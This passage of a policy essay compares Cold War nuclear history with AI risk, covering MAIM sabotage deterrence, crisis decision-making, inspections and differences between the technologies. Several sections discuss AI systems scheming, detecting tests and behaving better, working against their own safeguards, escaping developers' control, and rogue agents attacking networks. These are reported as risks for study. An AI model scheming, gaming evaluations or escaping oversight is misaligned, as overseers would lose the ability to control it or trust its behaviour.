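False alarms are harder to rule out for AI projects than for missiles. Officers could dismiss NORAD's false alarms within minutes because the sensors showed no missiles, and even an alarm that fooled everyone would have ended when no missiles landed. Suspicion of a secret AI project can last for months, and analysts might never learn whether they were right, so they would get little of the practice that made missile-warning officers sceptical.

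There is more time to decide, though nobody knows how much. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections put months or years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence, while David Abecassis, one of their critics, thinks the process might take days or weeks. Turning superior AI into superior weapons would take longer. Pimpale estimates in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that a country with a sufficient lead in AI would need another two to five years before it could destroy a rival's nuclear forces.

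The political scientist James Fearon doubts that AI could enable a country to disable a rival's nuclear forces in a first strike. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that nobody could properly test such a strike in advance, and that the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably or keep its command systems off any network. If he is right, a country with a second-strike force can safely wait, which was also the best argument against launching missiles on warning. But second-strike forces such as submarines offer much less protection against an AI system that has escaped its developers' control.

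Sabotage is also easier to undo than a missile launch. Developers save copies of a model as they train it, so if a training run is corrupted, they may lose only the work since the last good copy. A mistaken cyberattack does far less harm than a mistaken missile launch, but a government may be more willing to order a cyberattack for that reason.

### A breakthrough during a blockade

Suppose China is blockading Taiwan and American warships are on their way. In the same week, American analysts notice that power use at a large Chinese data centre has doubled. China's best AI researchers have stopped publishing and travelling. In an intercepted message, an engineer writes that the models now run the laboratory.

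All three signs fit a recursion, but they also fit a country preparing for war. The army may have taken over the data centre to plan its supplies, the government may have told scientists to stay at home and keep quiet, and the engineer may be complaining about his job.

Before these reports, the analysts thought there was a 5% chance that a recursion was under way. In peacetime, they would expect each sign in 80% of real cases and in 20% of innocent ones. If the signs are independent, all three together raise the chance to 77%. But if the blockade makes each sign 60% likely even when no recursion is under way, all three raise the chance only to 11%, so the evidence is much weaker during the crisis, when the president is most frightened.

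The president can attack now or wait two weeks for better intelligence. Suppose for simplicity that an attack always stops the project but has a 5% chance of starting a major war, and that two more weeks of spying will settle whether the recursion is real. Suppose also that a real recursion is equally likely to become unstoppable at any time within a certain period, and that failing to stop it in time would be as bad as a major war. The table gives the chance of either disaster.

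| Estimated chance that the recursion is real | Attack now | Wait, if the period is six months | Wait, if the period is four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11% | 5% | 1.4% | 5.8% |
| 77% | 5% | 9.5% | 40% |

In the six-month case with the 11% estimate, waiting has a 0.9% chance of missing a real recursion (11% × 2 ÷ 26). A later, justified attack might also cause a war, which adds about 0.5 percentage points to the risk of waiting.

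A president with the correct estimate should therefore wait if a recursion takes months, but the decision is close if it takes weeks. Peacetime figures would favor attacking in either case. Having months to respond is an advantage over launch on warning, but it does not help a leader who is already convinced.

If the data centre really was planning the army's supplies, its sudden failure would look to Chinese commanders like the start of a war. They might draw the same conclusion even if the real cause was a broken cooling system. Fearon notes that a government cannot easily tell whether an enemy or its own mistake caused a fault in its systems. He thinks this uncertainty might make both sides a little more cautious about starting a military operation. Under MAIM, however, each side would have announced that it might cause such faults, so an ordinary breakdown would be harder to dismiss as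 an accident.

### Seeing a breakthrough

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that governments would attack harmless projects and miss dangerous ones. They can count chips and photograph data centres, but they can't photograph a better algorithm, which may matter just as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that had cost much less than comparable American ones. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them. Governments might also mistake a Chinese purchase of advanced chips for a race to superintelligence when China was only building a national cloud service.

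Spying can fill some of the gaps, but it also creates new ones. Technical details stolen to measure a rival's progress are also useful for catching up, so the rival will probably assume that was the purpose and tighten security. A government might also spread false information to make its programme look less advanced, which would give its rival reason to distrust even honest reassurances.

Vague thresholds add to the problem. *Refining MAIM* (2025), from MIRI, a research institute that favours halting superintelligence development, points out that AI already helps with AI research and will help a little more with each new model. A country could move towards a recursion in steps so small that none seemed worth an attack. Developers often cannot predict what their next model will be able to do, and foreign spies are unlikely to predict this any better.

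Hendrycks and Khoja reply that vague threats can still deter. American generals have suggested that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how destructive, and nobody has tested this by shutting down the American power grid. Hendrycks and Khoja also expect regular talks to make the line clearer over time. This is a fair answer to the claim that deterrence needs an exact threshold, but the example does not fit AI very well. An attacker would know that it was shutting down a country's power grid, but a company could automate the last part of its research without realising that a foreign government would regard this as the decisive step.

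MIRI would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power needed for the most advanced AI. Inspectors can measure both, which should mean fewer false alarms. But an earlier line would also prevent or delay many harmless uses of AI, and DeepSeek's success suggests that developers might learn to do more with computing power below the limit. It is probably still the better line for governments to enforce with force, because any dispute would at least be about something they could measure.

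### Would sabotage work, and would it stay limited?

Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, probably affected only about 11% of the machines it could have reached. MIRI uses it to argue that sabotage delays a programme without stopping it. In tabletop exercises MIRI describes, players acting for the United States and China commonly sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both projects continued more slowly. The exercises were only games, and there were few of them, but their results fit the Stuxnet case. Mazarr says neither country could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons.

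If mild sabotage only buys time, a government that is truly afraid will have to go further. In Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy tries to put numbers on this. He takes the case in which the United States leads and China wants to stop it:

1. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence.
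2. If so, he gives a 60% chance that China would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage or attack.
3. If that happened, he gives a 60% chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war.

Multiplied together, these give about a 25% chance that MAIM works roughly as its supporters hope. His figures also imply about a 17% chance (70% × 60% × 40%) that China attacks and the United States does not back down. All these numbers are personal judgements, but anyone who accepts them should find the 17% figure alarming.

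Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would be useful even against a country determined to race. Such a country would have to spend money protecting its data centres, which would slow it down, and it might choose research methods less likely to provoke an attack. If it hardened its project, refused inspections and ignored milder sabotage, its rivals could be confident that its intentions were hostile.

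That last inference is risky. A company may harden its data centres to keep out thieves or contain a misaligned model, and a government that has just suffered sabotage has obvious reasons to refuse foreign inspectors. The rival would then mistake defensive measures for proof of aggression.

Attribution causes a similar difficulty. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney doubt that MAIM could work as nuclear deterrence has, partly because a country may not know who attacked it. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a developer who expects sabotage will be deterred whoever is responsible. That is true before an attack, but afterwards the victim may well blame the rival it is already quarrelling with, even if another country was responsible. Russia, for example, has a weaker AI industry and might have its own reasons to sabotage an American or Chinese project.

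### What leaders believe

Karl Mueller, a RAND political scientist who wrote another chapter in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that the danger depends less on what advanced AI can do than on what leaders think it can do. A government may attack to prevent a disarming strike that was never possible. Mueller says there is strong historical evidence that wars do not start by accident, but this offers only limited comfort because a leader can deliberately attack for a mistaken reason, as the president does in the blockade example.

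Mueller sorts the ways of discouraging such an attack into three groups.

**Protect and preempt** means making an attack look unlikely to succeed. A country can guard, harden or hide its data centres, or spread the work so widely that no single loss matters. It can also attack the rival's weapons first, though that brings back the original danger. Protection costs money immediately, and an attacker can look for whatever is left unprotected.

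**Threaten and respond** means deterring an attack by threatening to retaliate. This should work well against bombing, since everyone would know who did it and the attacker might fear a nuclear reply. It works badly against quiet sabotage, because the attacker may expect to escape blame, and a threat of massive retaliation for a corrupted training run is hard to believe.

**Reassure and reward** means making it more attractive for a rival to leave the project alone. The leading country might share some of the technology or open parts of its programme to inspection. Mueller warns that reputations change slowly and that a rival will trust actions over words. He also doubts that the United States could easily make its AI industry vulnerable enough to reassure anyone, because the industry is so large and so much of it is privately owned.

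These approaches can conflict. Concealment protects a project from attack but gives foreign analysts less information, so they may fear a threat that does not exist. MAIM's supporters therefore want projects to remain visible and fairly easy to disrupt. Delaney concludes that anyone who prefers MAIM to an American race should oppose the strictest level of security for AI companies, which would leave model weights easier to steal. Governments can reduce the conflict by revealing where their data centres are and how much power they use, while guarding the weights. Mueller's preferred measures, such as spare capacity and better tools for tracing cyberattacks, also create little conflict, because they threaten nobody and require no concealment.

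He developed this approach further with a colleague in 2026. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes that the United States should aim to survive the transition to advanced AI whichever country leads it, by making the AI industry more resilient and preparing defences against new AI-enabled weapons. Mazarr's proposal is similar, but he would add formal American and Chinese promises not to attack each other's AI programmes. He admits that such promises would be easy to break, but a country that could absorb an attack or a rival's breakthrough would depend on them less. Its leaders would also have a reason to wait before acting, as they do when they have a second-strike force.

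### Does the threat exist anyway?

Hendrycks and Khoja's most important reply is that critics blame MAIM for dangers that come from the race itself. Intelligence agencies already spy on foreign AI companies, and military hackers prepare attacks on rivals' technology. No great power would calmly watch another gain the means to dominate it. If leaders will consider sabotage regardless of what scholars recommend, it is better for them to agree on limits and inspections beforehand.

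*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a game-theory study, supports part of this. It models the United States and China as players who would both do best economically by cooperating. In a single round, though, each does better by sabotaging the other, whatever the other does. The model becomes less stable when Root adds the possibility of preemptive strikes, which MAIM's critics fear, and more favourable to cooperation when both players face growing shared risks, such as misalignment.

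Real governments may not see themselves in that game. Mazarr reported in early 2026 that neither Washington nor Beijing seemed to expect a sudden, decisive defeat, and that Chinese experts mostly saw the competition as gradual. Mueller thinks China might even be content to let the United States get there first and then copy it. If so, a public doctrine of sabotage could help create the fear it is meant to manage. Mueller advises the leading country not to exaggerate AI's military potential, but Delaney notes that supporters of MAIM should want China to worry more about a race to superintelligence. Warnings about "superweapons" might persuade China to race or attack, whereas those about misalignment might slow both countries.

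The temptation to sabotage probably exists without MAIM, but it could grow stronger. As with launch on warning, writing sabotage into plans and practising it would make it easier to use. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that inspections and talks would make this temptation less dangerous, but governments could pursue both without first announcing that they intend to sabotage each other. MIRI also objects that the proposal is circular. A government is supposed to obtain inspections by threatening sabotage, but without inspections it cannot tell when to carry out the threat. Hendrycks and Khoja expect ordinary spying to fill the gap at first, so errors would be most likely in the early years.

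### What could two governments tell each other?

A RAND exercise shows how much a government would need to find out before it could begin such a conversation. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* describes a simulated meeting of senior American officials after rogue AI agents had launched a worldwide cyberattack. The participants found that they needed to know who or what was responsible before they could settle their response to other countries. Finding out may take days, as it did when OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents. If those agents had instead broken into a Chinese power company during a blockade, American officials might have denied responsibility in good faith and been wrong.

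A hotline would help with such mistakes once someone had found the cause. It would be less useful against suspicion of a secret breakthrough, because a government would deny a recursion whether or not it was hiding one. Hendrycks and Khoja's proposals include checking where chips are and using AI to help inspect data centres. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also writing in the RAND collection, warn that close inspection of AI could expose commercial and military secrets, so governments may accept only limited checks.

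Even a limited inspection could make waiting less risky than attacking. Suppose inspectors may examine only in broad terms what a data centre's computers are being used for, and that they clear 90% of innocent sites but also mistakenly clear 5% of guilty ones. In the blockade example, a clean report would cut the president's mistaken estimate of 77% to about 16%. If a recursion takes six months, waiting would then carry about a 2% risk of disaster, against 5% for attacking at once. The two governments would have to agree on the inspections before the blockade began, because neither would be likely to admit the other's inspectors during it.

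## Where does the comparison between nuclear weapons and AI fail?

A data centre would be harder to inspect than a uranium plant, because nobody has settled what its inspectors should look for. Only two isotopes are suitable for the core of a nuclear weapon, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has defined how much of each counts as a "significant quantity". In the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), the nuclear analyst Ankit Panda points out that AI has no comparable threshold, because how dangerous a model is depends on its data, training methods and design as well as on computing power.

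Nuclear weapons and AI differ in many ways. Some of these differences weaken a lesson from Cold War history, while others strengthen or reverse one.

### What an imperfect comparison can do

Hatz reviewed 43 works that apply nuclear history to AI, and her main finding is that the comparison can serve several purposes even if the two technologies are not closely alike. She disagrees with critics, who often say that the technologies are too different for the history of one to guide policy on the other. Nuclear history provides terms for describing rivalry, such as deterrence and stability, and cautionary examples of policies that failed. It also makes bold proposals easier to discuss by providing precedents, such as the physicist Niels Bohr's appeal to Churchill and Roosevelt to put atomic energy under international control.

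A comparison can be informative even where it fails. Many people have proposed an AI equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Scholars who examined the idea found that the agency had struggled to enforce its own rules, and that software is harder to monitor than uranium. These findings led several researchers to focus on controlling advanced chips.

Hatz makes a good case, but her choice of works favours it. She excluded works that didn't study a nuclear case in enough depth or made no recommendations for AI, so most of the writers she included had already decided that the comparison was worth making. A nuclear case is also useful as a warning only if it resembles the AI situation in some way. The false alarms of 1979 and 1980 are relevant to AI only where leaders would again have to act quickly on an unreliable signal.

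### An AI agent can keep trying

A hydrogen bomb has no goals, and even the doomsday machine that people feared in the Cold War was only an object. In the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, the defence analyst Iskander Rehman writes that nuclear security comes down to controlling people, through chains of command, locks and treaties. AI developers also have to control the system itself, which might outwit them.

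This changes how far anyone can trust a safeguard. If a safeguard stops 999 attempts in 1,000, a bomber crash that tests it once has a 0.1% chance of defeating it. An AI agent that can make 1,000 independent attempts has about a 63% chance of getting through at least once, and it may learn from each failure. Sandia's engineers faced a simpler version of this problem when they designed strong links that lock permanently after one wrong signal.

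Unlike a bomb, an AI system might work against its own safeguards. This possibility strengthens the Cold War warning about accidents and makes the nuclear record less reassuring, because American safeguards held through accidents in which no bomb was trying to explode. It also complicates a popular proposal. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) quotes Jason Matheny, a former White House official, who wants to find a "permissive action link for AI" that a country would be glad to see its rivals use. Permissive action links are coded locks on nuclear weapons, and they work partly because a bomb cannot guess the code or talk a guard into revealing it.

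Unlike a bomb, an AI system could also question a mistaken order. But its developers would have to know that it was objecting for the right reasons.

Rehman adds that militaries try to deceive each other's sensors, and that a steady flow of false data might damage whatever keeps an AI system aligned. Nuclear planners did not face this danger, because jamming a Soviet radar could blind it but could not make Soviet missiles pursue different goals. Rehman thinks nuclear powers might eventually agree not to tamper with AI systems connected to their nuclear forces. His argument gives them another reason to be wary of sabotaging a rival's AI, because the sabotage could cause the loss of control it was meant to prevent.

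### Delay has a price

Civilians lost nothing when the Strategic Air Command (SAC) stopped flying hydrogen bombs, but a delay in AI could deprive people of better medicines or cheaper services. Governments cannot easily avoid these losses by delaying only the dangerous part because, as Klyman and Piliero point out, a system that helps chemists find a drug may also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. The boundary is clearer in nuclear energy, where a power station can run without bomb-grade uranium or separated plutonium, and the United States has arrangements with nearly 50 countries on that basis.

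Suppose, with invented figures, that a new generation of AI would save 100,000 lives a year, so a three-month delay would lead to 25,000 deaths. If the delay is meant to prevent a catastrophe that would kill all eight billion people, it would save more lives than it loses, on average, if it lowers the chance of catastrophe by more than about one in 320,000. If the catastrophe would kill a million people, the delay has to lower the chance by more than 2.5 percentage points, which is much harder to achieve.

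The Cold War argument for slowing down is therefore weaker for moderate harms but almost as strong for the worst ones. The example may also overstate how much people lose by waiting. They keep using existing AI systems while a new one is delayed, and technologies with many uses, such as electricity, have often taken decades to spread. If hospitals need years to adopt a new model, a few months' delay at the start may matter less than other obstacles.

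### Who can order a halt?

President Kennedy could order locks for nuclear weapons in Europe, and Dick Cheney could order missiles off the alert bombers, because the government owned the weapons. By contrast, Klyman and Piliero report that companies built 51 notable machine-learning models in 2023 and governments built two. Experts at a meeting held by the Federation of American Scientists in February 2026 concluded that the US government could not manage AI through central secrecy or direct state control, and suggested using existing company and liability law. AI companies, unlike SAC, have customers who can sue them.

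Rebecca Gibbons, a critic of the nuclear analogy, thinks three parts of it deserve more attention: command, safety and the Manhattan Project. Her discussion of command in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) compares the American president, who alone can order a nuclear launch, with the heads of the leading AI companies, who can decide to release a model that might eventually harm millions. She finds the comparison useful as a warning against giving one person so much responsibility. Some nuclear-armed countries require more than one person to approve a launch, and members of Congress have proposed limits on the president's power to use nuclear weapons first.

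The comparison is weaker in how the two cause harm. A warhead can kill vast numbers of people within half an hour of a launch order. A released model does damage later, when people use it, for example, to attack computers or develop biological weapons. A company that keeps control of its model can also withdraw it, as Anthropic did under government orders in June 2026, so its decision to release the model is usually easier to reverse than a launch.

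Gibbons objects to the Manhattan Project framing on policy grounds as much as historical ones. In 2024 a congressional advisory commission recommended a similar programme for "racing to and acquiring" advanced AI, and in 2025 the energy secretary called the current race "Manhattan Project 2". She thinks such analogies are misdirecting policy and wants the government to have space and time to deal with the threats from AI. The framing also makes it harder to see who is paying. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the original project cost less than $50 billion, while investment in AI data centres exceeds $400 billion.

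The wartime race for the atomic bomb was partly imaginary. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022), Hitler decided in June 1942 not to rush to build one, because his advisers expected it to take three to four years and Germany needed the workers and materials elsewhere. People who cite the Manhattan Project as a reason to race are therefore relying on a case where the feared competitor had largely dropped out.

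Because AI companies are privately owned, a single order from the top is less likely to end a dangerous practice, and the warning about haste applies more strongly. American AI companies race each other as well as China, and in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, risk rises with the number of teams. Rehman also worries that a company might secretly hack a foreign rival during a crisis and start a conflict that no government chose. In *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than designing international frameworks. Private ownership supports their view, because a president who cannot control American companies has little to offer in a treaty.

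### A stolen model is a loose model

Cold War measures that protected a country from its enemy often made an accident more likely, but guarding model weights can make one less likely. A thief who copies a model's weights can run as many copies as his computers allow, and the developer may not notice, whereas a stolen bomb is a single weapon whose owner can see that it is gone. According to Klyman and Piliero, the thief can also cheaply remove common safeguards by training the model further.

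*Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) makes the same contrast. Nuclear fission requires rare materials and complex infrastructure, whereas a model can spread at little cost once its weights are released. Hatz notes that even researchers who liken chips to uranium accept that releasing weights has no direct nuclear parallel.

Security measures that stop thieves from stealing an AI model may also stop a misaligned model from escaping. This is a strong reason not to treat every AI security measure with the suspicion that airborne alert deserved, but it no longer applies if the developer publishes the weights. Of all the things a developer does, publishing the weights is the most like launching a missile, because nobody can recall the copies.

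### Would an AI lead be decisive?

A superpower that fell behind in a new weapon could still rely on its second-strike force. A country that falls behind in AI can do the same unless AI lets its rival destroy that force or block it. James Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that AI is unlikely to make either possible.

Fearon begins by pointing out that nuclear weapons let a country destroy an enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has less than half as many people as South Korea and about 2% as many as China, and its economy is tiny, but its nuclear weapons make it very dangerous to invade. Even if AI made the United States or China vastly richer, neither could safely conquer the other. Fearon compares older wars to wrestling matches, where size and strength mattered most. He compares nuclear crises to auctions in which each side bids by accepting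 risk, so the weaker side can win if it cares more about the outcome.

To escape this situation, a country would need a first strike that destroyed nearly all the enemy's weapons, or a nearly perfect defence. The first strike would depend on thousands of steps. If 3,000 of them had to succeed and each had a 99.99% chance of success, the whole attack would have about a 74% chance of succeeding. At 99.9% per step, that would fall to about 5%. Nobody could test the attack beforehand, so even a highly capable AI adviser could not reliably determine which figure was more accurate.

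Fearon thinks a perfect defence would be even harder to achieve. The attacker could use decoys, or missiles that change course unpredictably. If missiles became useless, it could smuggle small bombs across the border as criminals smuggle drugs. It could also choose its method by tossing a coin in private, and the defender could not predict the result with any amount of intelligence.

Fearon admits that an AI able to control people's minds would defeat these precautions, but he thinks discussion becomes pointless if people can credit AI with any power that physics allows. He concludes that neither a frantic race nor a preventive attack is justified, because getting advanced AI first is not likely enough to give one country dominance. Rehman reaches a similar conclusion from the long contest between those hiding weapons and those trying to find them. He expects AI to help each side in turn,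 so any lead may be brief and hard to judge.

It would also be hard to tell when somebody had reached the threshold, because nothing comparable to the fallout from a nuclear test would reveal the first superintelligence. In 1949 American and British aircraft detected the first Soviet nuclear test by catching radioactive particles in paper filters, and some senior officials still doubted that the American monopoly was over.

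If Fearon is right, a country with a protected second-strike force can still wait. A rival's AI is then less likely to be a decisive threat, so accidents make up a larger share of the remaining danger. If he is wrong, the situation looks more like 1958, when Wohlstetter had good reason to fear a surprise attack, and the case for speed is stronger.

Fearon's argument covers only part of the problem. He writes that he has no considered view on AI systems that threaten security by acting on their own. The threat of nuclear retaliation deters governments because they have cities to lose, but an escaped AI system has none. The threat also does little against what worries Fearon most, which is that AI may help individuals and small groups make biological weapons or spread distrust through whole societies. That danger comes from neither a rival state nor an accident, and it could justify tight control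 of some models even without an arms race.

### A number for warheads, but not for alignment

Gibbons also wants people to examine the safety part of the analogy more closely. Engineers at Sandia could test a switch until they were fairly sure how rarely it failed. AI developers can count failures too, such as cases of scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own goals while appearing to cooperate. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), OpenAI and Apollo Research reported that a training method called deliberative alignment cut the rate of scheming from over 10% to under 1%.

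That is real progress, but the figure describes behaviour in particular tests, and other tests might give a different rate. Unlike a switch, a model may also detect that it is being tested and behave better than it would elsewhere. Experts at the Federation of American Scientists' meeting described AI models as "spiky", meaning very good at some tasks and unexpectedly poor at others, so success in one setting is weak evidence of success in another. Developers also replace their models frequently, whereas the parts of a warhead stay much the same for decades.

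The nuclear figures were less solid than they look, because they depended on switches failing independently and on computer models that were sometimes misleading. But the engineers could study how a physical part failed. Alignment has no equivalent, so a developer could not yet show that an AI model met Carl Walske's limits, which weakens any proposal to copy them directly.

Somebody still has to decide how much risk is acceptable. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* notes that the developer may accept the scheming that remains after training. The Pentagon, rather than the designers, made that decision for warheads. Hatz describes proposals to do something similar for AI by making developers show that certain risks stay below agreed thresholds, as nuclear regulators require of power stations.

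### People disagree about what they are preventing

There is no shared understanding of what an AI accident is. Everyone who argued about Goldsboro agreed that the question was how close a hydrogen bomb had come to exploding over North Carolina, but Anthropic and the British AI Security Institute disagreed about what kind of failure their 2026 testing incidents were. Hatz finds that scholars often contrast this lack of agreement with the world's reaction to Hiroshima. Panda suspects that AI may never have a "Hiroshima moment" because its abilities and uses grow gradually.

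*Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford University, compares AI with nuclear winter rather than nuclear weapons. Nuclear winter is the cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause after a nuclear war. The comparison works well for gradual, interconnected harms such as disinformation and political division, but it is less useful for a single AI system that breaks into a network or escapes control.

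Agreement about nuclear danger was also limited. People knew what an explosion would do, but estimates of the yearly risk of inadvertent nuclear war are still very uncertain. Nuclear history can therefore still be relevant to AI even though people disagree about the size of AI accident risk. That disagreement equally weakens claims to know that accidents are the main danger or that they are a minor one.

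### One history, told by survivors

Hatz cites Toby Ord's warning that history offers no direct way to see what would have happened otherwise, and Zaidi and Dafoe's concern that researchers have only one case and a possibly biased record. For example, nobody can rerun the 1960s without airborne alert to see whether the Soviet Union would have attacked. Panda adds that experts still disagree about basic questions, such as whether leaders can control escalation, so people who seek nuclear lessons for AI may find conflicting ones.

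The choice of stories introduces another bias. American command posts routinely dismissed harmless detections, but hardly anyone writes about those. A history of security measures that backfired will also give more attention to the bombers that crashed than to the submarines that came home safely. One bomber over Thule helped expose a false alarm and another crashed, so either episode alone would be misleading about whether the flights were worthwhile.

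The historian Adam Tooze worries about the opposite bias. In *Against historic normalization*, Tooze (2026) argues that people who turn to history in uncertain times usually choose stories with a reassuring end. A reader may assume that governments will manage the AI race because they managed the nuclear arms race, but a nuclear war might have left nobody to make that comparison.

Near misses are better evidence of how something can fail than of how often it will. The documents show in detail how test data reached NORAD's live screens. An engineer can look for a similar path in an AI warning system without knowing how likely the original failure was. To estimate frequency, researchers would need to count uneventful cases as carefully as near misses.

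### What other industries would suggest

Nuclear weapons are one of many possible comparisons for AI. Klyman and Piliero mention University of Cambridge research that lists 55, and they suggest looking at fields such as aviation, finance, medicines and dangerous biology.

| Comparison | What it suggests for AI | Where it is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Aviation | Report and investigate every serious incident | Airlines can learn from crashes because each one does limited harm |
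| Nuclear power stations | Show that risks are below set limits before starting, and carry insurance | A reactor cannot be copied and changes slowly |
| Research on dangerous germs | Assess the risks in a secure facility before release | Testers may not foresee what a general-purpose model will do |
| US–Soviet agreement on incidents at sea | Restrict risky behaviour and give notice of large training runs | A training run is easier to hide than a warship |

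Aviation and nuclear power are more like AI than nuclear weapons are, because private companies sell a useful service and the public loses out when it is delayed. Both industries also show that technical fixes are not enough. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) draws on disasters in aviation, nuclear power, manufacturing and finance, and blames constant rush, compliance that exists mainly on paper, and standards that companies can easily game. It treats safety as a property of the whole system, including managers and their incentives, much as Perrow did after Three Mile Island.

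We can learn little about military rivalry from these industries. An airline regulator can ground an aircraft without fearing that a foreign power will gain a military advantage during the inspection. AI regulators may have that fear, and nuclear history is still the better guide to how it distorts decisions about safety.
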